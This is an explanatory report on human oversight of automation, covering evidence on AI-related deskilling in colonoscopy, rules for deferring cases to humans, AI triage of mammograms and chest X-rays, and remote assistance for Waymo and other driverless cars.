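This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening program in January 2022, during the second period. The centers then took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. The largest falls came at the two centers with the highest initial rates, and chance may partly explain those high rates.

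Another result also suggests that deskilling may not be the full explanation. On the days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was still below the original rate, though the difference could be due to chance. If the doctors had become worse only at working alone, the AI should have brought the rate back to at least its old level. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had become less careful both with and without the AI.

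Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused. They also argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for other reasons. That makes a lapse in attention more plausible than a loss of ability, and attention might recover much faster than skill.

### Later studies of colonoscopy

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that recorded 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The trial counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, whereas the Polish study counted adenomas of any size.

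| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the periods before and after AI in either group. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower afterwards, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. In Poland, the odds were 31% lower, with an interval from 11% to 47% lower. The Norwegian result is therefore evidence against a fall as large as the Polish one, but both results are compatible with a smaller fall.

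The two studies could also both be right if doctors mainly became less careful about tiny growths, which the Norwegian measure leaves out. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). But advanced adenomas are rare, so the study could easily have missed a moderate change.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital in Japan for three years, where half of the examination rooms had AI. Detection in the other rooms did not decline, and doctors with high initial detection rates improved even without the AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring, but notes that the study covered a single center and that its team included developers of the AI.

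In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) pointed to a worrying difference in the Japanese data. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in patients examined without AI and only 16 in a group of the same size examined with it. Henry and East suggested that the AI might distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answered that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across. A doctor is unlikely to overlook a growth that large, so a difference between the two groups of patients seems the more likely explanation.

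Together, these studies do not establish that AI makes experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy. They provide less evidence about people who learn with AI from the start, because the less experienced Norwegian doctors had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies and were not compared with a similar group training without AI. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes an editorial warning that trainees could come to depend on AI, which would hide their lack of skill until they had to work without it.

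There is some evidence for this concern in programming. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes an Anthropic trial in which 52 software engineers completed a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant scored 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. The trial measured what the engineers learned from one task, not whether they lost existing skills.

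### Practicing without the machine

The obvious remedy is to keep practicing. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or use a simulator if that isn't possible. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues similarly propose in *When AI Meets Expertise* (2026) that early-career doctors practice detecting polyps both with and without AI. They base this on interviews with 13 Canadian doctors and have not tested it.

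The Polish results give some reason to doubt that a short period of unaided practice in each shift would preserve doctors' skills. After the doctors began using AI, they still performed 47% of their colonoscopies without it, far more practice than a short period in each shift, but their unaided detection rate fell anyway. If AI caused the fall, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it. The Japanese doctors also worked both with and without AI, and their unaided detection rate held up. Neither study compared different amounts of practice. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

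Some doctors avoid the problem by switching the AI off. Most of the late-career doctors whom Barkun and colleagues interviewed had stopped using it because they found its frequent alerts distracting and doubted it helped them. Some studies have counted 26 or 27 false alarms per colonoscopy, most of them very brief. These doctors still get practice working without the AI, but their patients lose any benefit it would have brought.

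That benefit can be substantial. In the American study that Calafiore describes, which covered over 334,000 colonoscopies, the adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those that did not, a difference in change of about five percentage points. If doctors lost six points whenever the AI was unavailable, as in Poland, detection would still improve overall as long as the AI was available for more than about 55% of colonoscopies. This estimate is rough because the two countries' patients and detection rates were very different. It is also unclear how much the extra detection helps patients. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, many of the additional adenomas are tiny, and no randomized trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces cancer or deaths.

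Some old skills may become unnecessary. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. But keyhole surgeons still perform the operation themselves. Someone checking a machine's work needs to be able to judge its answers for as long as it makes mistakes that nothing else will catch.

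Even frequent unaided work gives little practice for rare emergencies. A driver could steer by hand every day for years without having to recover from a sudden failure. Bainbridge recommended realistic simulators for skills that require fast, accurate responses. She also wanted operators to practice general problem-solving strategies, because trainers cannot simulate faults that nobody has thought of. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

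## Can the machine pick the cases that need a person?

People watch a reliable machine badly because they so rarely have to intervene. A system that could identify its doubtful cases would avoid much of this problem. It could pass those cases to a person and decide the rest itself, as a driverless car does when it refers a confusing road layout to remote staff. The person would then know that each case needed attention. But deferral only works if the system picks the right cases.

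### When to decline

Chow's rule, which dates from 1970, covers the simplest situation. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and declining to answer cost c. If a program's chance of being wrong about a case is e, answering costs e on average, so the program should decline when

e > c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates the rule with two possible answers and a c of 0.2. The program answers "yes" if the probability of yes is above 80%, "no" if it is below 20%, and declines in between. It doesn't need the exact probability, since 88% and 96% lead to the same answer.

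In medicine, some errors do more harm than others. Suppose a missed cancer scores 1, an unnecessary recall 0.02 and a radiologist's reading 0.001, where higher is worse. If p is the chance that a woman has cancer, the average score is p for clearing her, 0.02 × (1 − p) for recalling her and 0.001 for asking a radiologist. The best choice is to clear her if p is below 0.1%, recall her if it is above 95%, and ask the radiologist otherwise. These scores are invented, but they suggest why software might clear many women without help and recall hardly any. Most women are very unlikely to have cancer, and few mammograms raise the chance above 95%.

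### Comparing the machine with the person

The calculation above treats the radiologist as infallible. A better rule compares the two. Let m be the machine's chance of error on this case, h the person's chance of error on it, and t the cost of the person's time as a fraction of the cost of an error. The machine should defer when

m > h + t

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that this rule is the best possible when t is zero, and note that a penalty for using the expert's time is easy to add. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the penalty for deferring in the same way, as the expert's error plus a fixed amount.

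Suppose an error is as bad as 200 readings by a radiologist, so t is 0.5%. A chest X-ray shows a faint shadow. The machine has a 20% chance of being wrong about it, and the radiologist, who can also read the patient's history, has an 8% chance. The machine should defer, because 20% is more than 8.5%, the radiologist's chance of error plus t. A second X-ray is badly blurred, and the chances of error are 30% for the machine and 35% for the radiologist. If the X-ray can't be retaken, which would be better, the machine should keep this case, even though it is more likely to be wrong than it was about the first. Under Chow's rule with a c of 10%, both cases would go to the radiologist.

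Here is how the rules compare over 10,000 X-rays:

| Kind of X-ray | Number | Machine's error rate | Radiologist's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 8,000 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Faint shadow | 1,500 | 20% | 8% |
| Blurred | 500 | 30% | 35% |

The machine alone would make 490 errors and the radiologist alone 375. Chow's rule requires 2,000 human readings and gives 335 errors. Comparing the machine with the radiologist requires only 1,500 readings and gives 310 errors, so the pair is more accurate than either alone.

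That result assumes the machine can tell the three kinds apart. If it mistakes a third of the faint shadows for clear X-rays and keeps them, it makes 100 errors on those 500, where the radiologist would make 40. The total rises to 370, and nearly all the advantage over the radiologist is gone.

### Learning to defer

One way to build such a system is to train one model to diagnose and another to predict when the expert will be right, then give each case to whichever of the diagnostic model and the expert is more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag object that this trains the diagnostic model without accounting for which cases the expert will take. A model with limited capacity may then use much of it on cases that will go to the expert.

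They give an example with two groups of cases. The expert is always right about the larger group, partly thanks to information the model lacks. The model can only separate healthy from ill with a straight line, which works well for the smaller group. If it is trained on everyone, its line is a compromise that doesn't separate healthy from ill properly in either group. It would do better to leave the larger group to the expert and fit its line to the smaller one.

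Their method, learning to defer, trains the diagnosis and the deferral rule together. Each training case needs the right answer and a record of what the expert said. The model has one output for each possible diagnosis and an extra one for "defer", and the outputs add up to 1. Training minimizes

L = −log P(right answer) − k · log P(defer)

where P is the model's output, and k is 1 if the expert was right about the case and 0 if not. When the expert was wrong, training only pushes the model towards the right answer. When the expert was right, it also pushes the model towards deferring.

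In the faint shadow example, the machine's best diagnosis is 80% likely to be right and the radiologist is 92% likely to be right. With ideal training, the outputs would be 0.80/1.92 = 42% for the best diagnosis, 10% for the alternative and 0.92/1.92 = 48% for "defer". The largest is "defer", so the radiologist gets the case.

Mozannar and Sontag expect joint training to help most when data or model capacity is limited. They tested it on everyday images, offensive language and chest X-rays, but the experts in the X-ray test were simulated. Real radiologists change jobs, get tired and learn, so a hospital would have to keep collecting their decisions to update the rule.

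CoDoC, a simpler system that Google researchers published in 2023, left the diagnostic model unchanged and learned from past cases at which model scores doctors had been more accurate than the model. In a test on stored British mammograms, it cut false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers. Such gains aren't guaranteed. The confidence rules that Shi and colleagues tried did slightly worse on average than the person or the model alone, whichever was better.

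### Confidence and calibration

All these methods need a usable estimate of how likely the machine is to be wrong. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right in about 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probabilities are badly estimated. For example, if a model reports 97% confidence on each of 1,000 cases but gets only 85% of them right, a program with a c of 5% would answer them all and make 150 errors instead of the expected 30.

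Besides being calibrated, the model's scores have to separate the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. If 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, a program that gives every woman a 0.6% chance of cancer is perfectly calibrated but useless for deferral, because it gives no reason to pick one woman over another.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to decline to make a prediction. In ambiguity rejection, the case is of a familiar kind but the model cannot decide it, perhaps because a harmless lump and a tumor can look identical on a mammogram. In novelty rejection, the case is too different from anything in the training data.

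A model's confidence score does not reliably show whether a case is unfamiliar. The model learned a line that divides its training cases, and an unfamiliar case may fall far from that line and so receive a high score. A separate program can compare each new case with the training data and stop unfamiliar ones before they reach the model. But Hendrickx and colleagues note that this filter cannot take the model's mistakes into account, and that engineers typically use it only to detect novelty. A hospital would probably want both the confidence score and the filter.

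### When the scores shift

Distribution shift can make a deferral rule fail even if the model still ranks cases well. This happened to the Google screening system in London, whose old threshold recalled far too many women. In the same study, Kelly and colleagues found that the system recalled 10.9% of women X-rayed on a newer machine and 6.3% of those X-rayed on an older one from the same manufacturer.

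If the scores drift upwards, too many cases go to people, who soon complain. A downward drift is more dangerous. Some cancers then score below the threshold and the software clears them, while the radiologists' workload falls, which looks like an improvement.

Counting the cancers found is a slow way to notice a change. If the number falls from 6 to 5 per 1,000 women, 10,000 women will yield about 50 cancers instead of 60, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 8. It takes about 24,000 women before the drop is twice the usual random variation. A fall in the recall rate from 5% to 4% is equally clear after about 1,900 women, so it makes sense to monitor recalls and the scores as well. These also fluctuate, and Kelly and colleagues saw large changes from week to week in the results of both the AI and the human readers.

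### One reader or two

The MASAI trial in Sweden is the best test so far of letting software decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. If a tenth of women score 10, 100 women need 110 readings instead of 200, a cut of 45%. Lund University reports a cut of 44%.

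Gommers and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard reading by two radiologists. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are found between screenings. There were 82 in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the standard group (1.76 per 1,000). Specificity was the same in both groups.

This is a non-inferiority result. The aim was to save work without harming women, so the researchers needed to show that AI was not meaningfully worse, and they set the limit at a 20% increase in interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end is below the limit, so the result met the criterion. An 18% increase would have meant about 17 more interval cancers among the roughly 53,000 women in the AI group. The interval also includes no difference, so the trial did not show that AI prevents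 interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) says that AI "achieved a 12% reduction", although chance could easily produce a difference of that size (p = 0.41).

Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8% without it. These figures imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, as the group without AI did, its sensitivity would still have been 78%. So most of the rise comes from finding more cancers at screening, some of which might never have harmed the woman.

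The trial shows that AI can choose which mammograms need a second reader. It did not test whether AI can choose which ones need no reader, because a radiologist read every mammogram. The AI also marked suspicious areas, so the trial cannot separate the effect of these marks from the effect of choosing which mammograms got a second reader.

The scores flag a smaller share of the cancers that radiologists miss. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, an AI system gave a score of 10 to 92.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 40.0% of interval cancers. In the comparison of software versions, an update to the system used in MASAI raised the share for cancers found at screening from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. Some interval cancers were presumably not visible on the earlier mammogram, or did not yet exist,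 so no version could flag them all.

### The German screening study

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a system closer to full deferral. The study, known as PRAIM, used software from Vara, a Berlin company that Bunk co-founded. The software labels the least suspicious mammograms "normal". For the most suspicious 1.5%, it shows a warning and marks the area, but only after a radiologist has judged the mammogram normal. It shows no assessment for the rest. In an earlier test on stored images, this division of labor was more accurate than either the AI or radiologists alone.

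PRAIM covered 461,818 women at 12 sites, and at least one radiologist used the AI for 260,739 of them. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled about the same share of women in both groups.

The study was not randomized; the radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it for mammograms labeled normal, then switched to another program for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so more than half of the reported gain depends on the statistical correction for this habit. Eisemann and colleagues tested the correction in several ways and got similar results.

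The warnings led radiologists to 204 cancers in mammograms that they had first judged normal. The "normal" labels were also fairly reliable. Radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms had that label and found 20 cancers. That is about 95 recalls for each cancer, compared with about 7 in the AI group as a whole.

Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the 56.7% of mammograms that the AI labeled normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

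However, the calculation includes only cancers that somebody found, and the label may have made radiologists less careful. They typically spent 16 seconds on a mammogram labeled normal and 30 seconds on one without a label. In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the AI had classified as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. In the AI group, they found 1.3 per 10,000. The difference has borderline statistical significance, and the radiologists' habit of switching programs may have contributed to it. Interval cancers should be a better test, but the published results do not yet include them.

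### Scans that nobody reads

In September 2026 Vara received European certification for its AI to report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM, the main published evidence, tested AI alongside radiologists, not on its own. Vara does not expect screening programs to adopt the new mode immediately, and national guidelines would have to permit it. Vara's monitoring software returns a site to full human reading if recalls, cancer detection or signals from the equipment move outside set limits.

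Software has been able to sign off some other scans for longer. In 2018 the American regulator authorized IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the result. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, signs off chest X-rays with no abnormal findings and sends all others to a radiologist, according to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*. Oxipit estimates that ChestLink can handle 15% to 40% of daily reporting.

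The share is lower among very sick patients. AuntMinnie reports that in a Danish study of 1,529 hospital patients, ChestLink could have removed up to 120 of the 429 normal X-rays (28%) from radiologists' work. It would also have cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, so it would have handled 8.5% of all the X-rays. Louis Plesner, who led the study, said that none of its mistakes was major.

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of this kind of software. The figures below are calculated from the counts it gives for four of those studies.

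| X-rays | Number | Share cleared | Share of abnormal X-rays missed | Abnormal X-rays among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals (ChestLink) | 1,529 | 8.5% | 0.9% | 1 in 13 |
| Dutch hospitals | 1,670 | 53.0% | 8.0% | 1 in 49 |
| Visa applicants in the United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 3.8% | 1 in 1,250 |
| Indian health centers | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 33.3% | 1 in 1,000 |

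The last two columns can give opposite impressions because of the base rate. The software in India missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, yet a patient it cleared was very unlikely to have one, because almost none of the patients did. ChestLink missed fewer than one in a hundred abnormal X-rays, but most of the Danish patients had something wrong with their chest. A clinic that looks only at how often cleared patients turn out to be ill could therefore be satisfied with very poor software.

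Vasilev also led the largest study of software in live use, which covered 575,549 preventive X-rays in Moscow. The software cleared 54.8% of them and missed 290 abnormal ones. The review lists no false alarms, which is hard to believe because it would mean that 45% of people at preventive check-ups had abnormal X-rays. Vasilev and colleagues put the usual figure at 1% to 20%. They may have counted every X-ray that went to a radiologist as abnormal.

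Studies also define "normal" differently. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, note that some exclude any long-standing or harmless change, while others allow minor ones. Patients with a normal X-ray may still need further tests, such as a CT scan for a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss.

Oxipit has installed its ChestLink software at Kaunas City Polyclinic in Lithuania for check-ups of employees, drivers and people going to work abroad, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. Sectra, a medical imaging company, has since bought Oxipit and sells the software to hospitals. British hospitals cannot let it report X-rays on its own, because the rules there still require a person to sign each report.

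When nobody reads the cleared X-rays, mistakes among them go unnoticed, so Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample. If one in 1,250 cleared X-rays is abnormal, a radiologist who checks 1,000 has a 45% chance of finding no abnormal ones. By the rule of three, radiologists would have to check 3,000 without finding a mistake to be reasonably sure that the true rate is below one in 1,000, and the clinic would have to repeat the check after each software update.

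### What is left for people

If software removes the easy cases, radiologists are left with the difficult ones. In PRAIM, radiologists in the AI group spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms labeled normal and 67 seconds on the others, or about 50 seconds overall. Removing the normal ones would cut the number of mammograms by 59%, but reading time by only 46%. If radiologists were still expected to read as many mammograms per day as before, they would have a third more work.

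People may also have to make more of the hardest decisions. Kelly and colleagues calculated that using AI as the second reader would cut ordinary readings by 46% but increase arbitration readings by 60%. In some clinics the most senior staff do the arbitration, so they may get more work while other readers get less.

A harder list could make radiologists more alert, because people watch better when there is more to find. In PRAIM's AI group, screening found cancer in about one woman in 155, but in one in 64 of those whose mammograms the AI did not label normal. The study did not measure whether this made radiologists more alert.

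Nash and colleagues worry more about fatigue and about radiologists' sense of what normal looks like. A radiologist who rarely sees a normal chest X-ray may start to mistake harmless variations for disease. Trainees would also have fewer chances to learn to call an X-ray normal with confidence, which can be harder than spotting disease. They suggest more frequent breaks, teaching sets of normal X-rays, and mixing some normal X-rays back into the list, which would also provide the random sample for checking the software. They have not tested these remedies, and each would use up some of the time saved.

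The change could also undermine the deferral rule, which relies on how often people err. Hospitals usually measure radiologists' error rates on an ordinary mix of cases. In the earlier example, if a day of nothing but difficult X-rays raised the radiologist's error rate on faint shadows from 8% to 12%, there would be 60 more errors, bringing the total back to 370. A hospital therefore needs to measure its radiologists' accuracy again once the software is handling the easy cases.

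## What do remote assistants do for driverless cars?

A driverless car that asks a person for help has to stay safe in traffic until the answer arrives, whereas a mammogram that screening software passes to a radiologist can wait.

Much of what outsiders know about this work comes from an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts. In February 2026 he sent 14 questions to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compared the job at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, to that of a dispatcher who advises human drivers. Waymo rejects a similar comparison to aircraft dispatchers, who monitor a flight from start to finish.

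### From question to answer

According to Waymo's reply to Markey, a request goes roughly like this:

1. The car meets an ambiguous scene. It may ask for help even if it could confidently proceed, as an extra check.
2. Waymo's system sends the question to a free agent whom the company has certified for that type of request.
3. The agent reviews the scene, then answers the question or suggests a path.
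4. The car compares the advice with what its sensors detect at that moment, and follows, delays or rejects it.
5. The agent returns to the pool and takes a request from another car.

The exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The car usually resolves the problem before the agent answers. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

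Some requests are trivial, such as checking whether a car is empty or clean. A specialist team in the United States handles more serious ones, which involve collisions, the police and tow trucks. After a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, the NTSB reports.

The companies also have to manage fatigue. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while staff at May Mobility work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes.

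Remote assistants' answers can also help train the system. Motional's training data includes paths that its staff have reviewed. About 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% in early 2026. These are shares of all interactions, so they don't show whether remote interactions have become less frequent.

### Advice and remote driving

A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates over a video link, so any delay in the connection is dangerous. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can be too much. A car at 30 mph travels about 13 feet in that time.

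Remote assistance is less sensitive to delay than remote driving because the car still brakes and steers itself. As of February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The median one-way delay was about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. At 25 mph, a car travels about 9 feet in 250 milliseconds but more than 180 feet if the agent thinks for five seconds, so the scene is much more likely to change while the agent is thinking than while the signal is traveling.

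The companies' replies, with further details that Markey's staff obtained, give this comparison:

| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay in milliseconds | Where they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines |
| Tesla | Advise, and drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not disclosed | Texas, California |
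| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | 333 at worst | United States |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | 300 from the car, 80 back to it | Nevada |
| May Mobility | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | 100 to 140, 500 at worst | Michigan |
| Nuro | Give limited advice | 200 | United States |
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Not disclosed | Texas, Pennsylvania |

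Tesla is the exception in allowing remote driving. Once its staff have tried everything else, they can take control of a car that has stopped or nearly stopped, so nobody has to go and move it. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but the company said in February that nobody had used it outside training.

Every company refused to tell Markey how often its vehicles request help, but Waymo's other figures imply an upper limit on how much help its cars can get. Seventy agents working around the clock provide about 42 million seconds of attention a week, and the cars drive over 4 million miles in that time, so the agents can give each mile at most about 10.6 seconds. A mile takes three minutes at an average of 20 mph, so even if the agents were never idle, they could attend to only about 6% of the driving. They therefore cannot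 be secretly driving the fleet. But a few seconds of help could still be essential to a trip, and without the number of requests, nobody outside the company can tell how often a car would have gotten stuck or made a mistake on its own.

### The school bus in Austin

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to pick up or drop off children. Waymo's cars started to violate this rule more often in September 2025. Waymo's explanation, given in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), is that an update changed how its software predicted other road users' movements. The software was designed to avoid obstructing buses, so after the update it treated some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and they drove on.

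Waymo installed a software fix on all affected cars between November 5 and 17, and in December filed a recall covering 3,067 cars. It knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions. The company said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, five of them in November after Waymo told it about the update, and asked the company to keep its cars off the roads around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. By late January the district had counted 23 violations, according to Education Week (2026).

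NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a violation on January 12, 2026 that involved a remote agent. Shortly before 8 a.m., in clear weather, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus coming the other way with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an agent in Novi, Michigan, who answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt.

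The car was right to stop, but a human's wrong answer then led it to make a mistake. November's correction alone could not have prevented this because it addressed a different fault.

Waymo and the other companies say that their vehicles can reject unsafe advice, but Markey's office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. The safeguard probably works better for some advice than others. If an agent suggests a path that a cyclist is blocking, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist. But if the car requests help because its software can't determine whether a bus's signals are active, the same software has little basis for rejecting the agent's answer. A safer design would not let the car move on the basis of one agent's "No" about a school bus, and might require a second agent to agree. An unnecessary wait delays the car by less than a minute, while passing a bus as children cross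 could kill one of them.

The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent answered "No". Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked a US driver's license or saw an outdated image. The agent was in Michigan rather than the Philippines, so long distance was not the problem. The wording of the question may have contributed, since "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Waymo assesses agents on speed as well as correctness, which could encourage hasty answers, but no published evidence shows that it did here.

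Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did. Human drivers clearly didn't set a high standard there, but their mistakes don't make the agent's answer any safer.

The NTSB has since added another Austin incident, from March 25, to its investigation (Talk1370, 2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would be 2027 or early 2028.

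NHTSA has opened a formal review of the recall, covering 2,895 cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. The agency will examine whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that opening a review is not a finding that the correction failed, and that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

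### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic signals. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, so many requests came in at once that the agents fell behind, and cars waited in streets that were already jammed.

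Just over 800 Waymos entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to The Voice of San Francisco and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, once waiting on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo staff or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars. The company says first responders moved only two, but the city's emergency director said her colleagues had become "default roadside assistance".

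Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Each car was following a cautious rule that made sense for one car at one broken signal but caused trouble when hundreds of cars followed it together.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 20 agents serve 800 cars and take 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car requests help once every 40 minutes, which makes 20 requests a minute and keeps half the agents busy. If the requests are independent, the number per minute typically varies by about 4.5 around that average, so it will almost never reach 40 and the company appears to have plenty of staff.

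Now the power fails, and each car needs an answer after every five minutes of driving. The cars send 160 requests a minute at first, and the line grows by about 120 cars a minute. It stops growing only because waiting cars don't ask new questions. If N is the number of cars, C the number of answers per minute and D the minutes of driving between requests, the wait settles at about

W = N/C − D

The wait here is 800/40 − 5 = 15 minutes. Each car drives for five minutes and then waits for 15, so about 600 of the 800 cars are standing still at any moment.

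Doubling the number of agents would cut the wait to five minutes, but 400 cars would still be stopped. To remove the line, the company would need four times as many agents, or cars that needed help a quarter as often. In reality, the delays could be even worse, because a stopped car blocks others, which may then need help too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images of the blackout, and warned that a poor system for sorting requests can make delays spiral. An agent might need to free the car at the front of a jam before any of those behind it, even if that car asked for help last.

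More agents would not help if the cars could not reach them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout disrupted cellular networks as well as traffic signals, although Waymo blames the backlog.

Waymo says its cars can find a safe place to pull over if they lose contact with an agent. That does little to help if they wait in a traffic lane while still connected. Smith says a car that pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 instead of Level 4.

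### Fewer questions

Waymo responded mainly by reducing the need for human help. It gave its cars information about power outages so they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". The company had introduced the confirmation checks during its early operations, when it had far fewer cars. It also says it has improved its staffing for major incidents, but at a city hearing in March 2026 it could not say how many people it had added.

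In the calculation above, cutting the cars' requests to a quarter works as well as hiring 60 more agents, and it still works if the network fails. But people then check fewer of the cars' decisions, so if those checks were catching mistakes, some will now get through. According to KQED, Waymo said the 7,000 crossings passed without incident. By the rule of three, that is good evidence only that the rate of incidents is below about one in 2,300 crossings, and an unknown number of the crossings had an agent's approval. Waymo has not published how often agents told a car to wait when it was about to go.

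Zoox also limits demand by monitoring how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, making fewer robotaxis available. During the blackout, Waymo eventually suspended service, but it first let trips in progress continue so that passengers could reach their destinations. A company that reduces its fleet before requests for help back up would leave fewer cars blocking traffic, but it would also refuse rides when people may badly need them.

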